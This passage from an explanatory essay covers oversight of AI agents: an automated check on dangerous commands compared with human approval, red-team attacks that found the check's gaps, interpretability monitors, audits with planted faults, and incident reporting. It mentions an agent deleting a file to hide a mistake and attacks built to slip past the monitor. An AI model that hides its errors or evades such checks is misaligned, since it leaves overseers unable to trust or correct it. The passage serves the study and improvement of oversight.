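Anthropic's automated check, an example of a second system, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions went on. The testers blocked only six commands that the check had let through. If every command had needed the approval of both, the two together would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. So under these conditions, a tired person added almost nothing to a good checker. A second overseer is most useful when its weaknesses differ from the first one's, so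 that it catches what the first one misses.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the check would stop. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with examples designed to find its weaknesses. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

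Checkers of this kind mainly judge an agent's actions and the text around them, while interpretability tools try to read a model's internal activity. These tools could reveal differences that the outputs don't show, such as whether an agent deleted a file because it was a duplicate or to hide a mistake. A monitor could then raise I(R;D) without making the reviewer read more commands.

This works only if the readings are correct. An overseer who trusts a misleading reading is like the pumping-station operator whose alarm panel has crossed wires. Researchers can check a reading with the intervention test that Li and colleagues propose for world models, but to measure how often the tool is wrong, they also need cases in which they know the model's true reason. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) see an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

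### What audits and incident reports tell the authorities

*The CASE Framework* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to interpret what a system does, intervene and override it. Overseers therefore need both knowledge, as in the law of requisite knowledge, and options, as in the law of requisite variety. A public authority is further removed from an AI system than these overseers and seldom sees its actions, so it depends on audits and incident reports for information.

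*The CASE Framework* cites an argument, based on requisite variety, that a one-time audit is in the "wrong variety class" for a group of agents that choose their own paths. The argument is right if the audit is meant to stop individual actions, because the audit happens before or after them. An audit also covers only a sample of actions, so it can easily miss rare harmful ones.

An audit is better suited to checking whether the company's own controls work than to looking for rare harmful actions. The auditor can plant 100 harmless imitations of such actions, as Anthropic did in its test, and count how many the reviewers stop. This directly measures the reviewers' knowledge, which an auditor cannot assess just by confirming that a named person approves each action.

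Incident reports are feedback, because they begin with harm that has already happened. If a law gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, the report comes too late to stop that incident, but it can help prevent the next one if similar incidents recur and the report gives enough detail to recognise them. Other companies can learn very little from "The agent deleted customer data." If the report also records that the agent had permission to delete, that the request for approval didn't name the database, and that the reviewer had already approved 60 requests that morning, they can identify three things they could change.

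Reports cover only harm that somebody noticed and traced to an AI system. Legislation can require a developer to report what it knows, but a developer that keeps no usable logs may have little to report. Fewer reports may therefore mean either that systems have become safer or that companies are looking less closely. Authorities can tell which only if they also get information from other sources, such as customers, staff or their own tests.

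Those who oversee AI systems also need supervision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents Victor Frimpong's comparison of five existing supervisory systems, including Swiss anti-money-laundering supervision and American securities regulation. He finds that no single arrangement suits every task. Delegation to specialists works for bounded technical tasks, while direct state involvement is better for tasks that need legal force. If the state delegates, it has to supervise the delegates' competence, independence and performance, which he calls meta-supervision. For AI auditors, this could mean giving two of them the same system with the same planted faults, without telling either about the other, and comparing what they find.
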